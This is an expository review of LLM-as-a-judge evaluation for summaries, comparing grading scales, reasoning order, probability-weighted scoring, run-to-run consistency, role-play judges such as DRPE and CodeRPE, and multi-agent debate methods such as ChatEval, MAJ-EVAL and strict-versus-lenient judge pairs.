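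In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same items, including summaries, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. For each scale, they compared the models' average with the students' average using an intraclass correlation, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, falls when the actual scores differ. On SummEval, the correlation was 0.582 for the 0 to 5 scale, 0.463 for 0 to 10 and 0.567 for 0 to 100. The paper recommends the 0 to 5 scale, but there were only 25 SummEval items, and the lead over 0 to 100 is too small to be conclusive. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest with the 0 to 10 scale.

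The six models also disagreed with one another about the summaries much more than the students did. On the 0 to 5 scale, the reliability of the models' average was 0.573, compared with 0.930 for the students'. Some of that gap comes from averaging 12 students but only six models, though it is too large for that to explain all of it.

A developer could avoid scales by asking only whether a summary is acceptable. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found that four judges were less robust when scoring student essays from 1 to 6 than when answering yes or no about harmful content. However, a score counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly, which is harder with six options than with two. The judges' essay scores still had Pearson correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the targets. Layout changes, such as extra spaces or blank lines, brought the lowest average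 results in two of the three sets of tests that included them. The samples were small, with only ten essays, but a developer can easily give every summary the same layout before judging it.

Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgements to GPT-4's prompt, one for each possible outcome. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers changed places rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They left the examples out of their main tests because the longer prompts cost four times as much and greater consistency didn't necessarily make the judge more accurate.

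### Reasoning before or after the score

With G-Eval's form, the judge gives only a score. Chiang and Lee left out the generated steps, compared this form with three other endings to the prompt, and measured the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and SummEval's human ratings.

| What the prompt asks for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
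| An answer in any form | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Analysing the summary first should plausibly help, but it is less obvious why explaining the score afterwards would, since the model writes from left to right and the score is fixed before the explanation begins. Chiang and Lee guess that a model asked for an explanation picks scores that are easier to explain. The second row is more puzzling. When ChatGPT was free to answer in any form, it mostly wrote a single number, as it did under the first prompt, yet that number was usually closer to the human ratings.

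They next added a few lines asking the model to behave like a human annotator. Correlations dropped significantly for G-Eval's score-only prompt, but not for the prompts that asked for an explanation. A developer who tried this role with only one of these prompts would be misled about its effect.

Wang and colleagues calculated scores from the model's probabilities, as G-Eval does, and found that judges were more accurate without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B rated answers separately, it got 79.3% right without reasoning and 72.7% with it. Once a model has written reasoning for one view of an answer, it puts nearly all the probability on a single score, so the probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty. When GPT-4o rated answers separately, reasoning first cut the spread of its scores by more than half.

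The two results may be compatible. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 complete responses for each summary and averaged the scores, so different lines of reasoning could lead to different scores, while Wang and colleagues used one line of reasoning for each judgement. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so a developer should test both options. Small models that choose between two answers may need the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed it from Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, its accuracy on MT-Bench comparisons fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

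### Reading out the score

If the model in the earlier example had given 0.3 to a rating of 3 and 0.1 to a rating of 5, the weighted average would have been 3.8 instead of 4.2. The most likely rating would still have been 4, so a judge that prints only that rating would have scored the two summaries the same. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that very different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely rating, and that keeping only that rating discards the rest of the information.

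Using a judge's most likely score instead of the probability-weighted average of its scores noticeably reduces accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B used a nine-point scale without written reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs. On those pairs, the weighted average was still higher for the better answer 69% of the time.

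A yes-or-no verdict can be converted to a number in the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total probability of all the tokens that mean "yes" or "no". This requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the commercial service in that study returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty tokens are enough for a five-point scale but can't cover every score from 0 to 100. If the probabilities are unavailable, the obvious substitute is to ask the model several times and average its answers.

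### Running the same judge again

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, its verdict can change between runs. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is handling, but the study didn't test this.

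Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a larger effect when GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Rerunning the same set-up changed the win, loss or tie outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. The outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts that had been exact ties, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner.

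Asking for the verdict without any reasoning made the judge more repeatable, with 2% to 7% of outcomes changing. It also more than doubled the share of ties, from 18.5% to 43.5%. Frequent ties can make a judge more repeatable, but they don't help much in choosing between summaries.

Changing the judge can have the same hidden effect. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall score moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed. That was 19 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 ran again a few months later. Ayyagari checked 15 expected orderings of pairs of models, such as a newer version beating an older one. Twelve held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held with every judge that tested them.

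Developers can reduce the random part by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1 and found that, on average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. It took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. The study used only 29 tasks. The answers were chosen to be close in quality, so easier comparisons should need fewer runs.

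But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues took one, three and five votes from their smallest Qwen3 model, and its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.5% to 48.2%. The model made nearly the same mistakes each time, so the extra votes corrected few of them. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports that LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers it judged, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, although neither agreed well with people.

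Small differences between systems need careful interpretation. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public administration, ran its GPT-4o mini judge ten times on samples of 200 items. The uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so the paper recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

Yorke's method of measuring change can also be used to compare a plain judge with one given a role. Suppose 24% of verdicts differ between the two. If the plain judge changes 20% of its verdicts on a rerun and the judge with a role changes 16%, the average is 18%, so the role accounts for only about six percentage points of the difference. The developer would then need human ratings to tell whether those changes were improvements.

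## Writing roles and counting their votes

Wu and colleagues tested role-play judging against human ratings in 2023. Their method, DRPE, has GPT-3 compare two summaries while playing seven roles, each with a vote. It matched people's ratings better than a plain prompt did. But the plain prompt produced only one vote, so the improvement could have come from the roles or from counting more votes.

### Static and dynamic roles

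Three of the seven roles are static, meaning that Wu and colleagues wrote them by hand and used them for every article. The critic checks for fluent writing, clear sentences and good wording. The news author checks the summary against the article. The general public role describes readers who want updates "on the investigation". That phrase suits a crime story, but it also appears in the prompt for the Heard interview, which wasn't about an investigation, so it is probably left over from another article.

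The other four roles are dynamic, meaning that GPT-3 writes new ones for each article based on who would read it. A coarse prompt asks for readers with common occupations, and a fine prompt asks for readers with different levels of knowledge about the events. For an article about an FBI reward for information on a missing woman, Naomi Irion, the coarse prompt produced politicians, academics, law enforcement and the general public. The fine prompt produced Irion's family, residents of Nevada and the general public.

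With the handwritten role, that makes three versions of the general public, and each could get a vote. DRPE removes such near-duplicates in two steps. A network called Sentence-BERT turns each role's name and description into an embedding. A standard procedure called k-means then sorts the embeddings into $k$ groups. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each role to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make the total squared distance between the roles and their centres small:

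$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x \in G_c} \lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the embedding of a role in group $G_c$ and $\mu_c$ is the centre of that group. DRPE keeps the role closest to each centre and drops the others.

Clustering with k-means removes roles with similar descriptions, but those roles may not have similar opinions. In the Heard example, the descriptions of the Heard fan and the Depp fan are identical except for the name. Both roles were kept, and they voted for different summaries, but k-means could easily have put them in one group.

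### Seven votes in one prompt

GPT-3 receives the article, the two summaries and all seven roles in a single prompt, and writes a vote and a reason for each role. This is cheaper than sending the article seven times. One of the summaries is the candidate, which is the one DRPE is scoring, and the other is the reference. A vote for the reference adds nothing to the score. A vote for the candidate adds a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on how probable the model considered the words of its own reason:

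$$\text{score} = \sum_{j\,:\,\text{role } j \text{ votes for the candidate}} \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{K_j}\sum_{k=1}^{K_j} \log P(t_{j,k})\right)$$

Here $K_j$ is the number of tokens in role $j$'s reason and $P(t_{j,k})$ is the probability the model gave to the $k$-th of them, given everything before it. Averaging the logarithms and then taking the exponential gives the geometric mean of the probabilities. For a reason with three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the weight is the cube root of their product, about 0.71. Without the averaging, long reasons would get tiny weights just for being long.

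Suppose the article is about a new tram line and the four dynamic roles are a commuter, a shop owner, a local politician and an engineer. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Role | Vote | Mean log-probability | Weight | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Candidate | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Critic | Candidate | −0.30 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| News author | Reference | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
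| Commuter | Candidate | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shop owner | Reference | −0.25 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Local politician | Candidate | −0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Engineer | Reference | −0.15 | 0.86 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **2.87** |

The candidate wins by four votes to three and scores 2.87 out of 7. The three votes against it have a higher average weight than the four for it, but the score would be the same if the model's confidence in the votes against had been very low.

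The weights are also a doubtful measure of confidence, because they depend on how the reason is worded. A stock phrase about clear writing is easy to predict even when the choice was close. A reason that names a particular mistake in the summary is harder to predict, so it would probably get a lower weight.

### The Heard and Depp votes

For the Heard interview, GPT-3 came up with four dynamic roles: fans of Amber Heard, fans of Johnny Depp, readers of celebrity gossip, and people interested in the legal system. It chose the longer summary as the Heard fan, who would want more of her opinions, as the gossip reader, who would be attracted by how she came across, and as the legal reader, who would want more detail about the case. It clearly chose the shorter summary only as the Depp fan, reasoning that such fans might not like how Heard came across in the longer one.

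Anyone might guess these reasons from the names of the roles. A real Depp fan, or a lawyer who had followed the trial, would probably have noticed at once that the longer summary is misleading about the verdict. GPT-3 didn't mention this in either role, and as the legal reader it even preferred the misleading summary for its detail. Wu and colleagues present the example as showing that the model can capture different perspectives, but they didn't ask any real fans or lawyers.

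### The results

Wu and colleagues used SummEval and two newer collections, CNN2022 and BBC2022, each containing human judgements of summaries of 100 news articles from 2022. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human judgements. The judging model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since replaced, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Average | SummEval | CNN2022 | BBC2022 |
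|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.526 | 0.455 | 0.554 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3 with a plain prompt | 0.636 | 0.503 | 0.713 | 0.692 |
| DRPE | 0.761 | 0.683 | 0.816 | 0.784 |
| DRPE, one call per role | 0.753 | 0.672 | 0.822 | 0.766 |
| DRPE without clustering | 0.733 | 0.665 | 0.782 | 0.751 |
| DRPE without dynamic roles | 0.705 | 0.669 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| DRPE without static roles | 0.683 | 0.604 | 0.734 | 0.711 |

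They also varied the number of dynamic roles from none to six. On CNN2022, the correlation was highest with four roles and slightly lower with six. On BBC2022, six roles were no better than four.

Calling each role separately lowered the average correlation by only 0.008 and slightly raised the correlation on CNN2022, so the paper's conclusion that every component is essential is too strong for the single prompt. The dynamic roles also added only 0.014 on SummEval, compared with 0.074 on CNN2022 and 0.081 on BBC2022. This may be because the critic and the news author already cover much of what SummEval's experts rated. Imagining a politician or a relative of the missing woman doesn't obviously help predict how an expert would rate a summary's grammar.

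### Easy summaries and familiar references

All these correlations are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only the best and worst summaries. For SummEval, they kept the two summaries of each article with the highest expert ratings and the two with the lowest, out of 16. For CNN2022, at least three people per article had picked the best and worst of three summaries, and the researchers kept a pick only if two of them agreed on it.

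Suppose a panel rates five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge rates them 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5. The Pearson correlation is 0.6. If a researcher drops the middle three, the panel and the judge agree on the remaining two, so the correlation rises to 1. The judge has not improved; the correlation is higher because the summaries it got wrong were removed. DRPE's 0.683 on SummEval is therefore not comparable with the 0.514 that Liu and colleagues' G-Eval reached, since G-Eval's figure includes the middling summaries.

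Another problem with CNN2022 is that the model that judged the summaries had also written the references, so every vote was a choice between its own summary and another one. Models often favour text like their own. If GPT-3 favoured its own reference equally against every candidate, all the scores would drop and the correlation might not change much. But in the paper's opening example, one candidate summary comes from GPT-3 and a clearly worse one from a model called T0. If people often preferred GPT-3's summaries, a judge that only favoured its own style would appear to share their preferences.

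Neither problem explains why DRPE did better than the plain prompt, because both judges saw the same summaries and references. The difference in the number of votes could explain it.

### More roles also means more votes

A single vote can only put a summary above or below the reference. Seven votes can also distinguish a narrow win from an easy one, and random mistakes in some votes can cancel out. Both effects raise the correlation with a panel, even if none of the seven votes is better than the plain judge's single vote.

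A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose every vote has a correlation of $r$ with the panel's ratings and of $\bar\rho$ with every other vote. If the votes count equally, the correlation between the total of $k$ votes and the panel is

$$r_k = r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho}}$$

If the votes are all identical, $\bar\rho$ is 1, the square root is 1 and the extra votes add nothing. With the plain prompt's $r$ of 0.636 and seven votes that correlate with one another at 0.65, the result is

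$$0.636 \times \sqrt{\frac{7}{1 + 6 \times 0.65}} = 0.76$$

which is DRPE's average. So seven votes no better than the plain one could account for the whole improvement, provided they differ from one another to that extent. Wu and colleagues don't report how often their roles agreed, so there is no way to check this.

The tests that removed some roles don't settle the matter, because they also removed votes. Three votes were left without the dynamic roles and four without the static ones. But the results don't match what vote counting alone would predict. With the same assumptions, the formula gives 0.73 for three votes and 0.74 for four, while the actual figures were 0.705 and 0.683. The four dynamic roles did worse than the three static ones, so their votes were either less accurate or more alike. Removing the clustering step also lowered the average, although it should leave at least as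 many votes as before. The choice of roles therefore seems to have had some effect, and mixing the two kinds may have helped because they made different mistakes.

The fraction under the square root is also a standard measure of how many independent votes a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to the mistakes of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and for each of 1,000 pairs Kohli had the answers of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.391:

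$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The nine models' votes were about as informative as two independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

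Seven roles played by one model are likely to be more alike than nine different models. In a single prompt, the model's earlier votes are also in its context when it writes the later ones, though DRPE's similar result with separate calls suggests that this made little difference. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) measured how much a new prompt changes a panel's votes. Its panels of 16 votes predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something to see which does better. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.736 between two panels that used different models and 0.878 between two that used the same model with different prompts. Between each panel and the real results, it was only about 0.2. On the 36 tests where both same-model panels were unanimous, they always picked the same side.

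When all seven roles choose the same summary, their votes are therefore not seven separate confirmations. Unanimity still has some value. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, agreement with the real results rose to 0.39 on the tests where the panels from both models were unanimous, but these were only 21% of the tests.

### Whether it matters which role

*Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tests roles on summaries of computer code, which are short descriptions of what a piece of code does. In its method, CodeRPE, the model plays a code reviewer, the code's original author, a code editor or a systems analyst. The prompt gives the role, a description of one quality to look for, instructions for the task, and four sample summaries with scores from people. In each role, the model gives the summary one rating from 0 to 4. CodeRPE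 compares the roles instead of combining their votes, because the researchers wanted to find the best role for each quality.

The study compared GPT-4's ratings of 300 summaries with the average ratings of 15 students with at least five years of software development experience. The table shows the Spearman correlations when the judge had no reference summary.

| Role | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
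|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | 0.823 | 0.827 | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0.816 |
| Original code author | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| Code editor | 0.834 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.809 |
| Systems analyst | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.805 |

All four roles did much better than BERTScore, which reached 0.643, but their averages were within about 0.011 of one another. With 300 summaries, the standard error of a correlation this high is roughly 0.02, although the estimated differences between roles are somewhat more precise because all four judged the same summaries.

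The best role also changed when the judge could see a reference summary, for every quality except consistency, where it was still the code reviewer. The code reviewer replaced the editor as the best role on coherence, the editor replaced the code reviewer on fluency, and the systems analyst went from last to first on relevance. If the systems analyst really judged relevance better, it's hard to see why that would show only with a reference, so most of these differences are probably noise.

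The main comparison has no judge without a role, so it can't show whether the roles helped. GPT-4 may have done well because of the sample scores and the description of the quality being judged. In a test with the older text-davinci-003, adding the four samples raised the average correlation by 3.59 percentage points. Repetition also seems to have helped. The average of three runs with that model reached 0.775, compared with 0.724 for a similar prompt in another test by Wu, Wan and colleagues. The set-ups may not match exactly, but the difference of about 0.05 is more than four times the gap between the best and worst roles.

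Roles can differ more when their descriptions specify how to judge. Lu and Lin (2023), in *Characterised LLMs Affect its Evaluation of Summary and Translation*, had a model score texts as a teacher, a proofreader, a travel writer and an internet troll. They reported better results from identities that stressed strict standards and a command of several languages, and found that a more critical identity did better on translations than a milder one. A developer could ask for strictness without assigning an identity, so it isn't clear that the identity was needed.

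Real professions can also be a source of useful roles. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, 2026) uses interviews with witnesses to crimes, and bases its roles on how police review a case. An officer, an inspector and a senior inspector assess each summary of what happened, what the witness stated as fact, or what the people involved were like. The system also uses these assessments to revise the summaries, so a higher score after revision may only mean that the model made the changes it had suggested. People therefore have to judge whether the summary really improved.

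### Roles against no role

A fair test of DRPE would give the plain prompt seven votes as well. Each vote would come from a separate call, with the same criteria in every prompt and a temperature above zero. A third judge could use seven rewordings of the plain prompt, to test whether rewording alone works as well as assigning roles. Three studies from 2026 make parts of this comparison, but none does so for summaries.

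The simplest test compares one vote with a role to one vote without. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models check answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning against the correct answers. They added one of six roles to the prompt, such as a strict judge, a lenient judge or one concerned with logic. The table shows the models' accuracy when they gave a quick verdict without reasoning. Each figure is based on nearly 65,000 verdicts.

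| Model | No role | Worst role | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 76.6% (lenient) | 87.1% (logic) |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2% | 86.7% (helpfulness) | 87.8% (safety) |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 88.4% (industry) | 89.7% (logic) |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 89.3% (safety) | 89.4% (lenient) |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 89.3% (lenient) | 89.9% (logic) |

The roles raised accuracy in only 12 of the 30 cases. The two strongest judges barely changed with any role. Qwen3-4B improved with all six, by up to 2.2 points, so a role description alone can help a model. The largest losses came from roles that changed the standard. Under the lenient role, which called for forgiving errors and giving partial credit, Llama-3.1-8B passed many wrong answers. When the models reasoned first, the strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points because it led the model to reject correct answers. These questions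 have right answers, but a role might matter more for a judgement of taste.

da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, tested a judgement without a right answer. Their model rated how positive or negative 50 photographs of city scenes were. It did so about 1,194 times per photograph while playing people of different gender, income, politics and personality, and five times with no role. The most common answer of the five plain runs matched people's ratings as well as the most common answer of the role-players, or better, on every version of the task. The role-players had far more votes and still gained nothing from them.

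The roles also made the ratings more extreme. The model chose the most negative or most positive rating 77.8% of the time with a role and about 65% without one, while people did so 35.3% of the time. Da Silva and colleagues used a single small model, and their roles differed mostly in demographics. Roles that describe a skill or an interest could have a different effect.

*Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026) is the closest match in the number of votes. Jung and Na had 32 AI agents, each with its own background, expertise and personality, talk with a chatbot on 15 tasks and score it. They then repeated the experiment with 32 identical agents that had no role. They measured the reliability of each panel's average scores with an intraclass correlation, which here estimates how closely another panel of the same kind would reproduce them. The correlation rose from 0.29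 for one agent to 0.93 for all 32 with roles, and from 0.30 to 0.93 without them. Nearly all of the gain in reliability therefore came from adding agents, though this doesn't show that either panel's scores were right.

The roles did make a difference in a smaller test, with eight agents per set-up on three tasks. Agents with an elaborate role, which included a diary and simulated emotions that changed during the conversation, gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.087 and noted 13.2 points per session about the chatbot's strengths and faults. With a simple role, the figures were 0.160 and 9.0, and with no role they were 0.164 and 8.6. DRPE's one-sentence descriptions are much closer to the simple roles, which hardly differed from no role. A single agent run eight times also noted 12.8 points per session, so using eight different personas added little to that count. Jung and Na didn't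 check whether the faults the agents noted were real.

Their result may not carry over directly to summaries. Each of their agents had its own conversation, so even identical agents saw different behaviour from the chatbot. Judges of a summary all read the same text, and extra votes from a plain judge may add little, as they did for Yang and colleagues' smallest model. Roles could still make seven calls more useful if they make a model's votes less alike without making them worse.

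*Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), a paper on judging model-generated user interfaces, objects to repeated plain votes for a different reason. Running a judge many times samples only one point of view, whereas users have several. The paper also criticises roles that are only labels, and proposes tying each role's ratings to documented evidence.

This objection matters if a developer wants to know how different readers would react, but in that case adding up the votes is the wrong way to use the roles. In the Heard example, a majority vote picks the summary that misleads readers about the verdict, and the total hides the Depp fan's vote against it. A developer who kept the votes separate would at least see that one kind of reader might object, and could ask real readers of that kind why.

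## Letting judges with different roles confer

In DRPE, the roles only vote. If one role had noticed that the longer summary of the Heard interview misleads readers about the verdict, that role would still have had only one vote in seven. In a discussion, it could point out the problem and the others could change their votes. But the roles could also persuade each other of something false, or settle on a compromise that doesn't match anyone's ratings.

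### Who speaks when

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, let role-played judges talk before they vote. They presented the method at the ICLR conference in 2024, and later studies use it as a point of comparison. Each judge is a separate call to the same model, with a role modelled on those of Wu and colleagues. In the usual set-up, two judges take turns, speaking twice each. The first reads a question and two answers and gives an opinion. The second reads the same material and that opinion before giving its own. The judges don't have to agree. At the end, a program takes the majority vote, or the average if they gave scores.

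Taking turns gives the first speaker an advantage, because the other judges read that opinion before forming their own. Chan and colleagues therefore tried having all the judges speak at once in each round, and adding another model to summarise each round. With three judges, taking turns matched people's verdicts 60% of the time, and each alternative matched them 55% of the time. Longer discussions brought no clear improvement.

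In one example, three judges compared two lists of ways to deal with stress. The first preferred the more detailed list, the second made a case for the shorter one, and the third thought they were equally good. They ended with a tie, matching the human verdict. No one had found a mistake in either list, so the discussion only moved the judges towards the middle.

### Diverse and identical roles

Chan and colleagues tested ChatEval mainly on answers to 80 open-ended questions, and never on summaries. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT and one from a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. Three people compared each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard. A single ChatGPT judge matched it on 53.8% of the questions, and two judges with different roles matched it on 60.0%. For GPT-4, the figures were 61.3% and 63.8%.

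When both ChatGPT judges had the same role, described only as an annotator, accuracy fell from 60.0% back to 53.8%. The paper concludes that diverse roles are essential, but the difference is five questions out of 80. Two of the paper's tests also appear to use the same three-judge set-up, which scored 60% in one and 62.5% in the other.

Chan and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so two copies of a model with the same prompt would start from nearly the same opinion and have little to discuss. The test therefore shows that adding a second copy of the same judge is of little use, but not that roles are the best way to make judges differ. It also didn't include judges with different roles who vote without talking, so the gain could have come from the roles alone.

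On a second task, rating replies in conversations, GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.658 to 0.684 when two judges conferred. But the correlation fell from 0.774 to 0.722 for ratings of whether a reply made proper use of the facts supplied.

### Roles drawn from documents

ChatEval's role descriptions are short and general, such as a critic or a member of the public. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, argue that such roles are arbitrary, since one researcher might describe a teacher who cares about grammar and another a teacher who cares about keeping pupils interested. Their method, MAJ-EVAL, bases its roles on research papers about the people they represent.

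1. A model reads the papers and lists the groups they describe, what each group values, and the evidence for it. From a study of parents who read with their children, it noted that parents want questions that encourage curiosity rather than recall of facts.
2. It merges similar groups and writes a persona for each thing a group values. A persona has a name, age and profession, a specialty, psychological traits and social relationships.
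3. The personas in a group first rate the text separately. A moderator then picks who speaks next, giving priority to unresolved disagreements, until everyone has finished or the discussion reaches a set limit.
4. Another model collects the comments and averages the groups' final scores.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 70 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote about children's stories and on 102 summaries of medical research. Experts had rated the questions on grammar, relevance, connection to the story and suitability for young children. They had rated the summaries on fluency, the reported effect of the treatment, the strength of the evidence, and whether the patients, treatment and outcome matched those in a reference summary. The table shows Spearman correlations with the experts' overall ratings when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge.

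| Method | Children's questions | Medical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, one judge | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ChatEval | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MAJ-EVAL with one-sentence roles | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| MAJ-EVAL with full personas | 0.47 | 0.39 |

ChatEval's general roles did worse here than one judge with no role, although with another model, Qwen3-235B, they did better on the medical summaries (0.34 against 0.20). MAJ-EVAL did better than G-Eval on both tasks, but its lead of 0.05 on the medical summaries is small for a sample of 102. MAJ-EVAL also used many more judgements per text, which alone could raise the correlation, as with DRPE.

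The full personas clearly helped with the medical summaries. They contain both a life story and criteria for judging, and Chen and colleagues removed the two together, so the benefit may have come entirely from the criteria. The identities don't seem to have mattered much. When rating the strength of the evidence, personas who were users of health services had a correlation of 0.25 with the experts, slightly higher than the 0.23 for medical researchers.

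Chen and colleagues compared each group's scores before and after its discussion and found that the correlation with experts rose for 15 of 20 groups. Members of all 11 Claude groups agreed more with each other afterwards, while agreement fell in eight of the nine Qwen groups and stayed the same in the other. The judges playing researchers in child language matched the experts less closely after discussion because they started to consider matters outside the experts' criteria, such as richness of vocabulary. Comments on such matters could still be useful in written feedback.

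MAJ-EVAL was weak at judging grammar and, with Claude, fluency. Chen and colleagues recommend a single judge or an older automatic score for these qualities. Discussion also uses many tokens. Each group used about 18,000 per text, so four groups would use over 7 million to judge 100 summaries.

### A strict judge and a lenient judge

In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on 700 SummEval summaries and 600 Korean essays. Their judges were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen3.5. Each model judged both alone and as a pair of copies, one in a strict role and the other in a lenient one.

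The strict judge had instructions to assume that the summary had flaws until proved otherwise. The lenient judge had instructions to give the summary the benefit of the doubt and a score of at least 3 unless it had obviously failed. Both judges first rated the summary independently. In four further rounds, each judge read the other's previous scores and reasons and could revise its own. The final score was the average of their last ratings.

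The table shows SummEval results averaged over the six models. Error is root-mean-square error, and correlation is Spearman's. People gave these summaries an average score of 4.285.

| Set-up | Error | Correlation | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.935 |
| Two neutral judges, conferring | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.964 |
| Strict and lenient, conferring | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.831 |
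| Strict and lenient, scores hidden | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.667 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.672 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.498 | 0.417 | 4.228 |

The single judge gave scores that were too low, and the pair of strict and lenient judges gave even lower ones. On the essays, the pair's error was 0.935, compared with 0.644 for the single judge, and its correlation was 0.424, compared with 0.504.

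Averages over six models hide large differences between them. GPT-4o-mini accounts for nearly three quarters of the rise in average error on SummEval. Without it, the average would have risen only from 0.600 to 0.643. Both Qwen models ranked the summaries slightly better when two judges conferred than when one worked alone, although their scores were further from people's.

### Why the researchers blame the roles

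Song and colleagues considered two explanations for the pair's poor results. Exchanging scores might have pulled the judges towards the numbers they saw, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Alternatively, one role might have dominated the discussion.

To test for anchoring, the researchers hid the scores and let the judges see only each other's reasons. If anchoring were the problem, this should have reduced the error, but the error rose to 0.994. The average gap between the two judges' final scores also grew, from 0.076 to 0.224 points, so seeing each other's scores had apparently helped them coordinate.

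To test the effect of the roles, a neutral pair of judges had the same number of rounds and saw each other's scores, but their prompts favoured neither strictness nor leniency. Their error on SummEval was statistically indistinguishable from the single judge's. The strict judge had a large error even without conferring. Song and colleagues conclude that the roles caused most of the loss in performance, because removing them largely restored performance to the single judge's level.

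Gemma 3 27B alone had an error of 0.414 on SummEval, lower than any pair that put different models in the two roles. With Gemma as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, the error was 0.587. Swapping the roles raised it to 0.877, so the choice of model for the strict role mattered a lot.

But the roles can't be the whole explanation. The strict and lenient judges' separate scores average to

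$$\frac{3.672 + 4.228}{2} = 3.950$$

which is almost the same as the single judge's 3.935. If the two had never spoken, their biases would have cancelled out. Only after the discussion did the average fall to 3.831. Song and colleagues point out this pull beyond the midpoint themselves and call it strict-stance dominance. It needs both the roles and the discussion. The neutral pair doesn't rule this out, because two copies of the same judge have little to argue about.

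One possible reason is that a critic can point to a particular sentence, while a lenient judge often argues that nothing much is wrong. Each judge was instructed to accept points it could verify in the text, and it is easier to verify a fault than to verify that there are none.

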